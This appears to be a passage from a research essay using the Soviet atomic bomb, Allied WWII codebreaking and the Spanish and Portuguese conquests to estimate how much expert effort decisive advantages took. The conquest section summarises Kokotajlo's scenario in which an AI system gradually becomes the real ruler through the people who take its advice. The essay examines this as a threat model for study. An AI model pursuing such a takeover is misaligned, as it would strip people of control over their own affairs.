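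In the 1990s some retired intelligence officers claimed that spies, not physicists, were really responsible for the Soviet bomb. Khariton and Smirnov (1993) rejected this in *The Khariton version*. Yuli Khariton, as chief designer, had an obvious interest in doing so, but the history of the second Soviet design supports him. His colleagues began experimental work on their own design in 1948 and tested it in 1951. Shamberg reports that it weighed little more than half as much as the copied bomb and was twice as powerful. The copying had slowed work on this design, but Khariton accepted the delay because he wanted the first test to succeed.

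The pace of the Soviet project depended more on uranium supply than on bomb design. In August 1945 the Soviet leadership did not know where it would find enough uranium. Chernyshev (2025), a physicist at Russia's nuclear weapons centre in Sarov, argues that for this reason an earlier decision to speed up the project would hardly have produced a bomb sooner. A Soviet search party found a hundred tons of uranium oxide in Germany in 1945, and Holloway reports that Kurchatov thought this saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. So one lucky find may have saved about as much time as the complete design of a tested bomb, though at a different stage of the work.

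Problems at the plants caused further delays. Engineers had to close the first plutonium production reactor for a year. Machinery at the enrichment plant broke down constantly in 1948, and when the scientist in charge consulted German specialists, they were astonished by the plant's scale and had no suggestions. Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb in 1947. The project took four years from Stalin's order, compared with three for the Manhattan Project, but in a country that had lost some 27 million people in the war. The bomb still came sooner than outsiders expected, as five days before the test the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most probable date.

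It is harder to estimate how much expert thinking the Soviet project used. At the end of 1945, by Chernyshev's count, the country's main institutes employed just over 340 physicists, about 140 of them in nuclear physics, and just over 100 specialists in radiochemistry. If all the nuclear physicists and radiochemists had worked on the bomb until August 1949, they would have supplied about 900 person-years, or 1,600 with the other physicists included. Neither figure includes engineers or new graduates, and by 1949 the universities were sending the project 760 graduates a year. Since hundreds of institutes and design bureaus took part, the total could easily have reached several thousand person-years.

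That would not be surprising even for a project that already had the answer. Los Alamos accounted for only 1,000 to 2,000 of the Manhattan Project's 7,000 to 30,000 expert person-years. A country that could skip all of the Los Alamos work but had to repeat the rest would still need between 6,000 and 28,000. After the war many scientists argued that the only real secret had been that the bomb worked, which was roughly right about the design. Groves, despite his talk of the big secret, sided with those who replied, correctly, that industrial know-how was laborious to reinvent.

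### Which figure an estimate for AI should use

The first people to solve a problem have to spend effort on wrong turns, on measurements that nobody has made, and on finding out whether the goal is possible at all. The minimum effort is what a capable team needs once others have done those things. In bomb design, the first solvers spent at least 15 times as much effort as the later team, and perhaps several hundred times as much.

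To gain an advantage over everyone, an AI project must usually do something nobody has done, so estimates should start from how much expert thinking the first solvers needed. The Manhattan Project's total is the right kind of figure if the basic science has already been published, as the physics of fission largely had been by 1942. If the science is missing, that total is too low, and we can't tell from the history of the bomb by how much.

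The minimum effort is the better guide when somebody has already shown that something can be done, as when an AI system is set to reproduce a known weapon or technique, or a rival is trying to catch up with a leader. Even then, that knowledge replaces only some of the thinking. A rival that has seen the leader succeed may skip most of the design work but still have to develop its own production plants.

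The two figures are hard to separate because designers build on inherited knowledge. Dobson and his colleagues needed only three person-years because a great many people had spent twenty years adding to the published literature. An AI system trained on the open literature also inherits knowledge, but how much that helps depends on the problem and the date. With only the literature of 1942, the same three physicists would have lacked most of the measurements they relied on, and they could not have derived them from the published physics, however clever they were. Anyone applying the minimum figure to AI therefore has to ask what people have already published, or at least demonstrated, about the particular advantage in question. Some of the relevant knowledge may never have been published. Frank told his audiences that stolen blueprints might convey the basic facts about a bomb, but that most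 technical people would find it much harder to pass on the understanding behind them.

Hindsight makes the minimum figure look more widely applicable than it is, because once a project has succeeded, anyone can trace the shortest route to the result and mistake its length for the work the project took. People underestimate even the work that remains on a solved problem. In the autumn of 1965 the Livermore designers thought "a month or two" of further calculation would let them submit a final design, but they didn't submit it until December 1966.

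## Codebreaking in the Second World War

During the Second World War, a small number of Allied mathematicians and linguists worked out how the enemy's cipher systems operated and how to attack them. Tens of thousands of other people applied those methods every day, because the Germans usually changed the settings of their cipher machines daily and a message read a month late was rarely useful. The British used the name Ultra for intelligence from the most important enemy ciphers.

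### The mathematical breaks

The German armed forces enciphered much of their radio traffic on Enigma, a portable machine with a keyboard and a panel of lamps. Pressing a key sent a current through a plugboard, which swapped pairs of letters, and then through three wheels with scrambled wiring. A reflector sent the current back through the wheels by another route to light a lamp. At least one wheel turned with each keystroke, so the substitution changed from one letter to the next. Anyone who set up an identical machine the same way could read the message.

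In 1932 Marian Rejewski, a young mathematician at the Polish Cipher Bureau, worked out the wiring of the wheels in the German military's Enigma machine without having seen them. He used a German procedure in which each operator chose three letters as the starting position of the wheels and enciphered them twice at the beginning of the message. The first and fourth letters of the cipher text therefore stood for the same unknown letter, as did the second and fifth, and the third and sixth. From several dozen messages sent on a single day, Rejewski could write equations linking the machine's substitutions at those six positions, with the wiring of the wheels as the unknown.

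The equations had too many other unknowns until French intelligence passed on documents it had bought from an employee of the German cipher office. These included two months of daily settings, which let Rejewski remove the plugboard from the equations. He had worked out the wiring by the end of the year, and later called the documents decisive. He and two other mathematicians, Jerzy Różycki and Henryk Zygalski, then developed ways of finding each day's settings. According to an account published by the U.S. Department of Defense, the Poles read three quarters of all Enigma messages for a time in the late 1930s.

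In December 1938 the Germans issued two extra wheels. Operators now chose three wheels out of five, which raised the number of possible wheel orders from 6 to 60. The Poles soon worked out the new wiring, but they could not afford the equipment to search ten times as many orders. In July 1939 they gave their methods and copies of the machine to the British and French. *Bletchley Park and Big Science* (Smith, 2021) says that British codebreakers had largely given up on the military Enigma by then.

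The British agency, the Government Code and Cypher School, moved that summer to Bletchley Park, a country house north-west of London. Two of its new mathematicians, Alan Turing and Gordon Welchman, designed a more general attack on Enigma. Another recruit, William Tutte, led the reconstruction of a second German machine, made by the Lorenz company, which enciphered teleprinter messages between Berlin and senior army commanders. In 1941 a German operator sent two versions of a long message on the same settings. A colleague of Tutte's used them to recover about 4,000 characters of the sequence that the machine added to disguise its messages. Tutte and others deduced the machine's whole design from that sequence, although nobody at Bletchley Park saw a Lorenz machine until 1945.

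A US Army team spent 18 months on Purple, the main Japanese diplomatic cipher. *Setting the Stage*, the US National Security Agency's history of women in codebreaking, credits the decisive observation to Genevieve Grotjan, who in September 1940 noticed a correlation that her colleagues had missed.

The labour behind these breaks was small:

| Work | Assumed staff and time | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
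| Polish attack on Enigma, 1932–1939 | 3 people for 7 years | 21 |
| British attack on Enigma and design of search machines, 1939–1941 | 10 to 20 people for 2 years | 20 to 40 |
| British attack on the Lorenz cipher, 1941–1943 | 10 to 20 people for 2 years | 20 to 40 |
| Design of the Colossus computer, 1943 | 20 to 50 people for 11 months | 18 to 46 |
| American attack on Purple, 1939–1940 | 5 to 10 people for 18 months | 8 to 15 |
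| Total | | about 90 to 160 |

The British and American team sizes are guesses, and the table leaves out the Japanese army and navy codes. Those are difficult to include because codebreakers recovered the meanings of thousands of code groups a few at a time, with no clear line between breaking a code and producing intelligence from it each day. *A History of U.S. Communications Intelligence during World War II* (Benson, 1997) reports that 299 people in Washington were working on the main Japanese naval code at the end of 1942. Even with a generous allowance for work on the Japanese codes, the breaks probably took a few hundred expert person-years, fewer than Los Alamos used.

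The codebreakers also depended on material that no amount of thinking could have supplied, such as the documents the French bought. The British first read naval Enigma regularly in June 1941, with the help of papers captured from German ships. American naval intelligence officers obtained foreign cipher material by what Benson calls "clandestine access", mainly in New York and San Francisco.

### How machines replaced searching by hand

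Codebreakers who knew how Enigma worked still had to find each day's settings, and there were far too many possibilities to try one by one. Three wheels chosen from five could be arranged in 60 orders, and each order had 26 × 26 × 26 = 17,576 starting positions, for about 1.05 million combinations. The plugboard multiplied that number by about 150 trillion.

Turing's method avoided the need to search the plugboard settings. It began with a "crib", a guess at the wording of part of a message, such as the opening of a routine weather report. Lining up the crib with the cipher text showed which letters Enigma must have turned into which others. At each wheel position, Turing's machine, the bombe, assumed a plugboard partner for one letter and used electric current to trace what that implied for other letters. If every possible partner led to a contradiction, the wheel position was wrong. Welchman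 added a circuit that used the fact that if the plugboard turns A into B, it also turns B into A. This exposed contradictions sooner and left far fewer false results for people to check.

A British bombe took roughly 20 minutes to set up and run through one wheel order, so testing all 60 orders took about 20 hours on one machine, or one hour on twenty. A clerk testing one position a minute would have needed 17,576 hours, more than eight years of full-time work, for one day's settings on one network. The Poles had estimated that each of their six earlier and simpler machines, called bombs, did the work of about a hundred people.

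Colossus did a similar job for the Lorenz cipher, using statistics instead of logical contradictions. Tutte had found that when two of the machine's twelve wheels were in the right starting positions, a certain pattern appeared slightly more than half the time. Those two wheels had 41 and 31 positions, which gave 1,271 combinations. Checking them all against a 5,000-character message took about 6.4 million comparisons. Someone making one comparison a second would need about ten months. The first Colossus, an electronic machine with about 1,500 valves, read 5,000 characters a second from punched tape and could finish in about 21 minutes.

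Engineers at the Post Office research station in London, led by Tommy Flowers, built the first Colossus in 11 months, and Bletchley Park eventually had ten. By Smith's count, Bletchley Park could also use 332 bombes by 1945, over 100 of them in the United States. The US Navy built 120 of its own.

The machines arrived more slowly than the ideas behind them. The first bombe came in May 1940, but there were still only about six in late summer 1941. Smith (2014) argues in *How I learned to stop worrying and love the Bombe* that the agency turned to machines haphazardly and only when a series of crises forced it to. An internal history by one of Turing's colleagues describes "long and bitter battles" over whether to mass-produce an expensive device that might not work.

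Counting person-years therefore leaves out much of the codebreaking work. At the Polish rate of a hundred people per machine, 200 British bombes did as much searching as 20,000 clerks, more than twice the staff of Bletchley Park. Most of this was repetitive testing that took no expert judgement. But the experts' methods would have produced little without the machines, so converting this effort into computation means counting the machines' work as well as the human thinking.

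### Counting the people in daily production

Radio operators copied down enemy Morse signals, which reached Bletchley Park by teleprinter and motorcycle. Staff there found the cipher settings, deciphered and translated the messages, filed the details in enormous card indexes, and sent anything useful to ministries and commanders. Smith reports that listening stations in the United Kingdom intercepted about 40,000 messages in November 1942.

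*'Bright chaps for hush-hush jobs'* (Smith, 2018) puts the agency's staff at about 200 when the war began. Smith's later article gives just under 3,800 at the end of March 1943 and 8,955 in January 1945. If the staff grew at a steady percentage rate over the first 43 months, it doubled about every ten months and averaged about 1,220 people, which gives 4,400 person-years. Over the next 21 months it averaged about 6,000, which adds 10,500. The last seven and a half months of the war, at the January 1945 level, add 5,600. The total is about 20,500 person-years.

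The US Army's codebreaking service had 331 people at the time of Pearl Harbor in December 1941. It moved its headquarters to Arlington Hall in Virginia in 1942, and within a year 2,300 civilians and fewer than 800 soldiers worked there, according to Virginia Living's *Social Graces and Espionage*. By July 1944, Arlington Hall had 8,041 people. The navy's codebreaking service had 475 people in Washington in April 1942 and more than 1,000 by the end of that year. Invention & Technology's *The Code War* puts the navy's wartime staff there at 4,000. The staff had probably reached about that size by February 1944, when nearly 3,000 members of the women's naval reserve worked at the site.

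The same method gives these person-years:

| Year | Bletchley Park | US Army, Arlington Hall | US Navy, Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939–1941 | 1,400 | few | few |
| 1942 | 2,100 | 900 | 800 |
| 1943 | 4,300 | 3,500 | 2,100 |
| 1944 | 7,100 | 7,300 | 4,000 |
| 1945, to mid-August | 5,600 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| Total | 20,500 | 16,700 | 9,400 |

Together the three organisations used about 47,000 person-years. The assumption that staff grew by a steady percentage matters most for Bletchley Park's early years. If staff grew by a constant number of people instead, the estimate for those years would be 7,200 person-years rather than 4,400. Smith's earlier chapter gives a British staff of over 10,000 in December 1944, and using that number would add about 1,300 person-years.

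The table leaves out most of the people who intercepted radio messages. Britain's interception service employed about 10,000 people. A history book extract posted on the blog Far Outliers (2022) gives a figure of 37,000 for American army and navy communications intelligence at the end of the war, three times the number at the two headquarters. Including them and the British interception staff would raise the total to well above 100,000 person-years, roughly half or more of the labour that went into the atomic bomb.

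### How much of the work was expert

Most of the 47,000 person-years went to operating machines and clerical work. Each bombe needed ten operators to cover 24 hours, so 200 bombes required about 2,000 people, nearly all from the Women's Royal Naval Service. When Bletchley Park's staff peaked in January 1945, 2,546 came from that service and 1,553 from the Women's Auxiliary Air Force, which provided many of the teleprinter and other communications operators. Together the two services made up about 46% of the staff. A contractor employed another 400 operators and technicians to run a punched-card index, and others worked as typists, filing clerks, cooks and drivers.

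The machine sections depended on only a few researchers. According to a wartime report on the Colossus section, reproduced on the website Codes and Ciphers, the section needed two research cryptographers and 13 construction engineers each day. By the end of the war, it also had about 270 women operating its machines.

Salaries give a rough idea of the expert share. In 1945 the Foreign Office paid £1.4 million in salaries to the agency's staff, of whom about 3,360 out of 8,955 were civilians. That is roughly £420 per civilian. The agency offered senior translators £600 a year. Assuming the other civilians averaged £200, slightly more than half the civilians would have earned the senior rate, or about 1,800 people, a fifth of the entire staff. Some of these were managers, but the estimate also leaves out the many military staff who were linguists or intelligence analysts.

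An expert share of between 10% and 25% seems reasonable, and gives 5,000 to 12,000 expert person-years for the three organisations. Clerical work, machine operation and other support then made up between three quarters and nine tenths of the total. (Sex is a poor guide to who did what. About three quarters of Bletchley Park's staff were women, mostly in routine jobs, but Joan Clarke was among its leading cryptanalysts, and Grotjan had made the crucial observation about Purple.)

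So production probably took at least ten times as much expert labour as the breaks. The estimate for production overlaps with the Manhattan Project's 7,000 to 30,000 expert person-years, though the codebreakers' work was spread over many separate ciphers. Much of it was solving the same kind of problem each day, because the enemy kept changing the cipher keys.

The experts thought other kinds of labour were scarcer than their own. In October 1941 Turing, Welchman and two colleagues wrote directly to Churchill to complain of bottlenecks caused by a shortage of resources, according to The National Archives' *Record revealed*. Smith reports that one of their main complaints was the lack of women to do the supporting work.

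### The Battle of the Atlantic

Britain imported much of its food and all of its oil by sea, and German submarines, the U-boats, tried to cut off the supply. Their commander, Karl Dönitz, directed them by radio so that they could gather around convoys. This required a great many signals, which gave the codebreakers plenty to work on.

*The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (Hinsley, 1992) describes how much depended on reading those signals. Harry Hinsley worked at Bletchley Park and later led the writing of the official history of British intelligence. U-boats sank an average of 282,000 tons of shipping a month in the four months to the end of June 1941. Bletchley Park began to read naval Enigma that June, and the Admiralty used the decrypts to steer convoys around the waiting submarines. Losses averaged 120,000 tons a month in the second half of the year. Hinsley cites a calculation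 that the decrypts saved about 1.5 million tons, or 350 ships, after allowing for the growing number of U-boats.

The Germans were also reading British messages. Early in 1942, their naval codebreaking service, the B-Dienst, broke the cipher that the British, American and Canadian navies used for Atlantic convoys. At its best it read perhaps four fifths of this traffic, though only about a tenth soon enough to be useful. In February 1942 the Atlantic U-boats adopted an Enigma machine with a fourth wheel, and Bletchley Park could not read their signals for ten months. Germany therefore had the codebreaking advantage in the Atlantic for most of 1942. It also had many more submarines than before, and merchant losses on the convoy routes rose sharply that autumn.

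British sailors had recovered papers from a sinking U-boat in October 1942, and these helped Bletchley Park break the new system in December. Losses fell again until the end of February, but in March 1943 they returned almost to a level that Hinsley thinks would have disrupted Britain's supplies if it had continued. In mid-March about 40 U-boats sank 22 merchant ships from two convoys that the B-Dienst had helped them find. Knowing where the U-boats were no longer protected the convoys, because there were now so many submarines that a convoy steering away from one group was likely to meet another.

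The escorts grew stronger in April and May. Long-range aircraft began to cover the middle of the ocean, small aircraft carriers hunted submarines near the convoys, and escort ships had better radar and better equipment for locating U-boats from their radio signals. Decrypts helped direct these forces to their targets. The Allies sank so many U-boats that Dönitz withdrew from the North Atlantic before the end of May. Hinsley credits Ultra alone with the successful rerouting of convoys, but calls it only one factor in the offensive that defeated the U-boats, which would have been impossible without the new aircraft, ships and equipment.

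Other campaigns followed a similar pattern. In spring 1940 the British deciphered many German messages from Norway and France but had no secure way of sending them to commanders who could use them. In May 1941 they knew the full German plan for the invasion of Crete and still lost the island, though the attackers suffered heavy casualties. Hinsley considers the British superiority of about five to one in tanks and aircraft at Alamein in October 1942 more important than the intelligence. An army too weak to respond gains little from knowing what is coming, and ideas more generally depend on forces and factories in the same way.

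### Why the advantage depended on secrecy

Germany could have ended most of the British advantage by changing its machines or the way its operators used them. In 1944 Welchman warned that Bletchley Park's equipment had "only just been adequate" and that small enemy improvements might still defeat it. The four-wheel Enigma had shown how much such a change could do, even though the Germans introduced it without knowing their signals were being read.

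So the British concealed the source. According to Smith, in April 1940 no more than 30 officers outside Bletchley Park and the Secret Intelligence Service knew where the material came from. Other recipients got reports attributed to agents, including an imaginary spy called Boniface. The US Navy adopted a similar rule in 1942, under which subordinate commanders received orders based on the decrypts but not the decrypts themselves. Because of these precautions, commanders sometimes had to delay an attack until they had another plausible explanation for how they had found the target.

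Dönitz suspected more than once that the Allies were reading his signals. German specialists investigated and told him that Enigma was secure, so he blamed his losses on radar, spies or direction finding. The British made a similar mistake with their convoy cipher. They replaced it only in June 1943, after decrypted U-boat signals had helped to show that the Germans were reading it. Each side hid what it knew, which made it harder for the other to find and fix the weaknesses in its ciphers.

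### Did it shorten the war by two years?

The British government allowed a former intelligence officer to publish the secret of Ultra in 1974, and some early writers made very large claims for it. Deutsch's *The Influence of ULTRA on World War II* describes claims that it had a unique influence on the course of the war and conceivably on its outcome. Hinsley rejected the idea that Ultra won the war by itself. Britain had survived until June 1941 with little help from it, and he thought that once the Soviet Union and the United States were fighting Germany, the Allies would have won without it, but later.

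He reasoned step by step from what Ultra had done in each campaign. Without it, he argued, the German general Erwin Rommel would have taken Egypt in the summer of 1942. The Allies would then have needed at least another year to conquer North Africa and reopen the Mediterranean. Even if they had abandoned that campaign to concentrate on France, they would have had too few ships, because the U-boats would have done more damage in 1941 and remained dangerous for longer. Either way, he concluded, the invasion of Normandy could not have taken place in June 1944 and might have had to wait until 1946.

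He added that a later landing would have been harder, because by 1945 Germany would have completed its coastal defences and begun using new submarines and more jet aircraft. Even in 1944 the margins were narrow, and Ultra had helped the Allies identify and locate the 58 German divisions in the west with only two significant errors or gaps. In *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, a talk given at Cambridge the next year, Hinsley (1993) estimated that Ultra had shortened the war by at least two years and probably four. An NSA history gives a more cautious estimate of "perhaps as much as two years".

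Several historians think such estimates give codebreaking too much credit. W. J. R. Gardner's *Decoding History* (1999) treats Ultra as one of several important influences on the Battle of the Atlantic and doubts that it was decisive. Clay Blair argued in *Hitler's U-Boat War* that the submarines never came close to cutting Britain's supply line. If so, the codebreakers had less to prevent. John Ferris, who wrote *Behind the Enigma* (2020), the authorised history of Bletchley Park's successor agency, believes that the British public overrates Bletchley Park's contribution to victory.

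Hinsley's case is strongest for particular campaigns, where historians can compare the dates of decrypts, orders and sinkings fairly closely. It weakens as he adds steps, because the Allies would have responded to each setback. They might, for example, have moved long-range aircraft to the Atlantic sooner or taken shipping from the Pacific. Hinsley considered taking shipping from the Pacific and thought it would have shortened the delay without removing the other obstacles to an invasion.

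Postponing the Normandy landings by two years would not necessarily have postponed Germany's defeat by as long. The Red Army was advancing in 1944 and might have reached Berlin without a second front, though with heavier losses and perhaps later. The United States also had atomic bombs by August 1945, and had started building them out of fear of Germany. Hinsley acknowledged that nobody could say what the Soviet armies or the bomb would have done. His figure of two years is therefore a better estimate of how long the invasion would have been delayed than of how much longer the war would have lasted.

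## Conquests by small forces

The atomic bomb and Allied codebreaking drew on the economies of great powers, but in the early sixteenth century a few Spanish and Portuguese commanders won control of rich and populous places with between a hundred and about a thousand Europeans. In a blog post for AI Impacts, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) uses three of these campaigns to argue that a small group can take over a large region with only a modest advantage. If he is right, some great advantages took far less expert thinking than the Manhattan Project did. Kokotajlo wrote that he was not a historian, and several of his claims look weaker in light of recent historical work.

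### Mexico, Peru and the Indian Ocean

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in the spring of 1519 with about 500 soldiers. The University of Idaho's teaching page *Aztec Empire in 1519* also lists 200 to 300 Cuban and African slaves, 16 horses and 10 cannon. The Aztec empire had roughly six million people, according to the military writer John Walker, and more than 200,000 of them lived in its island capital, Tenochtitlan.

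Cortés reached the capital in November. According to Kokotajlo, he took the emperor, Montezuma, hostage and ruled through him. The expedition was illegal, and the Spanish governor sent a force twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him. Cortés marched to the coast, defeated the newcomers in a surprise attack and took the survivors into his own army. In the summer of 1520 the people of Tenochtitlan rose against the Spaniards and drove them out with heavy losses.

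Cortés returned to Tenochtitlan in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards, 13 boats for fighting on the lake, and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies. Kokotajlo puts the defenders at 80,000 to 300,000 warriors with 400 boats. The city surrendered on 13 August. Luis, in *The Fall of Tenochtitlan*, describes a brutal siege of 75 days.

Francisco Pizarro had 168 soldiers when he entered Inca territory in 1532. The Inca empire was larger than the Aztec empire, and historians often put its population at around ten million. Its ruler, Atahualpa, had just defeated his brother in a civil war. He agreed to meet Pizarro, who had promised he came in peace. Pizarro's men ambushed him, killed his attendants and held him hostage for months, giving orders through him. They then killed him, allied themselves with some of the Inca generals and took the capital, Cusco, in 1533. One of their puppet emperors,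 Manco Inca, later rebelled and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he could not retake the city. The last Inca resistance ended in 1572.

The third commander, Afonso de Albuquerque, helped the Portuguese king plan the campaign in 1506, eight years after Portuguese ships first reached the Indian Ocean by sailing round Africa. He meant to seize the ports that controlled the ocean's trade and shut everyone else out. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and more help from home than the two Spaniards had. His opponents were wealthy states with gunpowder, and in several battles they had more cannon than he did. In 1511 he took Malacca, a trading city in what is now Malaysia, with about 1,200 men. Portuguese chroniclers put the number of defenders at about 20,000. Kokotajlo considers the plan complete by 1513, but Albuquerque did not secure Hormuz, at the mouth of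 the Persian Gulf, until 1515, and he never took Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea.

### Why Kokotajlo thinks a modest edge was enough

All three commanders had a tiny share of the world's resources and knew little about the places they attacked. They also quarrelled with their own side. Cortés fought the men sent to arrest him, Pizarro's followers fought a civil war during the conquest of Peru, and Albuquerque captured Malacca against the orders of a rival.

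Kokotajlo accepts that technology mattered but doubts that it explains everything. He imagines Cortés giving all his equipment to 500 local warriors, training them to use it and going home. The warriors would have known the country far better than any Spaniard, but he doubts that they would have conquered Mexico, because he thinks they would have lacked the Europeans' skill in strategy and diplomacy. The conquerors were good at judging when they could break a promise and whom they could win over, while local rulers often misjudged them.

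Kokotajlo attributes this skill to experience, since one small corner of Europe is unlikely to have produced so many exceptionally talented commanders at once. In a follow-up, *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, he wrote down his expectations and checked them against a long narrative history. He found that Pizarro had interviewed Cortés before setting out, while the Incas knew nothing of what had happened to the Aztecs. Atahualpa let the Spaniards pass his defences and walked into the ambush with unarmed attendants. The Aztecs had excellent intelligence about Cortés from his arrival, but they learned what cavalry, cannon and armed boats could do only by losing battles.

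He concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region quickly with technology and cunning that are "better but not that much better" than its opponents'. Applying this to AI, he imagines that people who take an AI system's advice defeat those who don't, and gradually let the system become the real ruler. On this view, an AI system could take power without revolutionary weapons or the ability to persuade anybody of anything.

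"Not that much better" fairly describes the Portuguese lead in the Indian Ocean, but it understates the Spanish lead in America. Nobody in Mexico or Peru had iron weapons or horses, and the Aztecs never fully mastered the pike, the standard European defence against a cavalry charge. After his reading, Kokotajlo ranked horses as the most useful Spanish technology, followed by steel armour, steel weapons and guns. A shipbuilder in Cortés's force also organised the construction of boats for use on the lake. Kokotajlo suspected that these might deserve a higher place, because the Spaniards perhaps could not have won without them.

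### Counting the planners

Few people planned these campaigns. The core group in Mexico was Cortés, his main captains, and interpreters such as Malintzin, an enslaved Indigenous woman who became one of the most important people in the expedition. The numbers of planners below are guesses, and the estimate for Peru includes two earlier voyages on which Pizarro failed to reach the centre of the empire.

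| Campaign | Assumed planners and time | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico, 1519–1521 | 5 to 15 people for 2.5 years | 13 to 38 |
| Peru, 1524–1528 and 1531–1533 | 3 to 5 people for 4 years, then 5 to 10 for 3 years | 27 to 50 |
| Indian Ocean, 1506–1513 | 5 to 15 people for 7 years | 35 to 105 |
| Total | | about 75 to 190 |

The totals count everyone as a full-time planner, although captains spent much of their time marching and fighting. Even so, the conquests of Mexico and Peru each took less than 1% as much expert time as the Manhattan Project, using the project's lowest estimate of 7,000 expert person-years.

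The figures are much larger if they include inherited knowledge. Cortés had been in the Caribbean since 1504 and had taken part in the conquest of Cuba. By the time he sailed for Mexico, Spaniards had spent 26 years in the Caribbean learning how to seize land, find interpreters and exploit rivalries between local rulers. If 50 to 100 captains, pilots and officials were doing such work at any one time, they would have put in 1,300 to 2,600 person-years. The Portuguese had been raiding and building forts along the African coast for about 90 years before 1506. An average of 20 to 50 experienced navigators, shipwrights and commanders would add 1,800 to 4,500 person-years. The total is roughly 3,000 to 7,000 person-years, which brings the conquests close to the low estimate for the bomb.

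The total is too large to estimate usefully if it includes the expert thinking behind ships, steel and horses. People had been riding horses and working iron for thousands of years, and Spain shared both skills with most of Europe, Asia and North Africa.

Kokotajlo argues that three great conquests from the same small region in the same few decades can hardly be a coincidence. That suggests a common cause, and the likeliest candidates are advantages the commanders all inherited, such as ocean-going ships, weapons and colonial experience. The more these advantages explain, the less we can learn from the conquests about what a few dozen person-years of planning could achieve without them.

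### Who did the fighting

Historians have become suspicious of the centuries-old question of how a handful of Spaniards defeated the armies of huge empires. Dyck (2024) calls it misleading in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, a review of eight recent histories, most of which give Indigenous soldiers, guides and rulers a much larger part in the conquests. Matthew Restall had already done much to popularise this view. According to his *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, native people saw the events as a civil war of their own, in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary role.

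The most important allies in Mexico came from Tlaxcala, a state that had resisted the Aztecs for decades. Carballo (2021) argues in *Native conquistadors* that the conquest would have been impossible without such allies. The Tlaxcalans fought Cortés at first, but then gave him tens of thousands of experienced warriors, knowledge of the country, food and a place to retreat to. When Cortés first entered Tenochtitlan, he had about 250 Spaniards left, and HistoryNet reports that 2,000 Tlaxcalans went in with them as warriors, porters, guides and cooks.

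Restall estimates that by the end of the war against the Aztecs, there were 200 native soldiers for every Spaniard and the combined force was four to five times the size of the enemy's, according to a Kirkus Reviews article on his later book. With 1,000 Spaniards, that means about 200,000 allies faced 40,000 to 50,000 Aztec warriors. Kokotajlo's highest estimate for the allies is also 200,000, but his lowest for the defenders is 80,000. If Restall is right, Cortés's army was the larger one, and about 0.5% of it was European.

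If between 80,000 and 200,000 allied warriors served for all 75 days of the siege, they put in 16,000 to 41,000 person-years, several hundred times as much as the Spanish planners put in over the whole war.

Some of that labour was planning as well. Cañizares-Esguerra, reviewing Restall's 2018 book *When Montezuma Met Cortés*, summarises Restall's case that the Tlaxcalans chose the Spaniards' route to the capital and planned the massacre at Cholula, a city that had recently changed sides, and that the final siege was largely a war between native noble factions. Restall also argues that the captains, rather than Cortés himself, made the important decisions on the Spanish side. If one allied warrior in a thousand was a leader who made his own plans, the last year of the war alone would add 80–200 expert person-years, raising the estimate for Mexico from 13–38 to about 90–240.

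Restall (2016), in *Moses, Caesar, Hero, Anti-hero. The Posthumous Faces of Hernando Cortés*, makes the more debatable claim that Cortés was neither exceptional nor in control of events. About two thirds of the Spanish invaders died, and Restall suggests that Cortés's greatest achievement may have been to survive. But the Tlaxcalans had resisted the Aztecs for decades without overthrowing them, and the empire fell within two and a half years of the Spaniards' arrival. A few hundred foreigners evidently made a difference, if only by giving Montezuma's enemies a reason to attack together.

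Kokotajlo can accept most of this. He wrote that the conquests succeeded largely through diplomacy, and he treats finding allies and exploiting divisions as part of the skill he is trying to explain. People also do the fighting in his AI scenario. But relying on allies makes it harder to say who was using whom. The Tlaxcalans had their own reasons for the alliance, and Restall now thinks the phrase "native allies" is too centred on the Spanish, because local leaders often started these alliances.

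The Tlaxcalans helped Spain win the war but misjudged what it would do with the victory. Carballo explains that rulers in the region usually taxed the cities they defeated and left their politics and religion alone. The Tlaxcalans therefore had little reason to expect the direct rule that Spain imposed, though they kept some autonomy for the rest of the century. People who took an AI system as an ally could make a similar mistake, and this is the part of Kokotajlo's analogy that the newer histories support best.

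Peru fits this pattern less well. Dyck reports that Andean soldiers and people of African descent fought alongside the various Spanish factions, and that thousands of Cañari warriors accompanied the captain Sebastián de Belalcázar in the north. Inca forces also captured horses and made Spanish prisoners produce gunpowder. But Pizarro had no large native army with him when he ambushed Atahualpa. That ambush is the clearest example in the three campaigns of a tiny group using a good plan, surprise and better weapons to gain power over a vast state.

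### Smallpox and civil war

Europeans brought diseases to which people in the Americas had no immunity. Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520, between the Spaniards' first entry into Tenochtitlan and the siege. A few years before Pizarro arrived in Peru, an epidemic, probably also smallpox, killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac and his chosen heir. The war between Atahualpa and his brother followed their deaths.

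Several readers told Kokotajlo that this undermined his conclusion. He added the caveat that small forces can conquer large regions "in times of chaos & disruption, at least", but withdrew the caveat after reading three long histories.

Kokotajlo's best reply is that disease played no part in Albuquerque's success. He also argues that it mattered less in Mexico than people suppose. In comments under a copy of the post, he pointed out that smallpox arrived with the expedition sent to arrest Cortés, killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies, and left enough defenders for a long and intense siege. In his follow-up he put Cortés's chance of winning without the epidemic at more than 10%, and possibly more than 50%. He thought that the epidemic in Peru had helped Pizarro mainly by reducing Inca numbers and setting off the civil war, and that Pizarro would have done as well against a smaller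 empire divided for some other reason.

The reply about Mexico depends on how much Cortés had achieved before the epidemic. Kokotajlo believes that Cortés had ruled the country for several months through the captive Montezuma. According to Cañizares-Esguerra, Restall argues that Montezuma was neither a prisoner nor a puppet, and that he housed the Spaniards near his zoo as curiosities that added to his prestige. If Restall is right, Cortés had not conquered anything by the time smallpox arrived.

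Kokotajlo deserves credit for stating his predictions in advance, with probabilities, but his test of them can't settle this question because he scored them against William Prescott's nineteenth-century history. Dyck names Prescott as the main source of the tradition that recent historians are trying to escape, in which brave and resourceful Europeans act and Indigenous people mostly react. A reader also warned Kokotajlo about this. A book in that tradition was always likely to portray the Europeans as unusually cunning.

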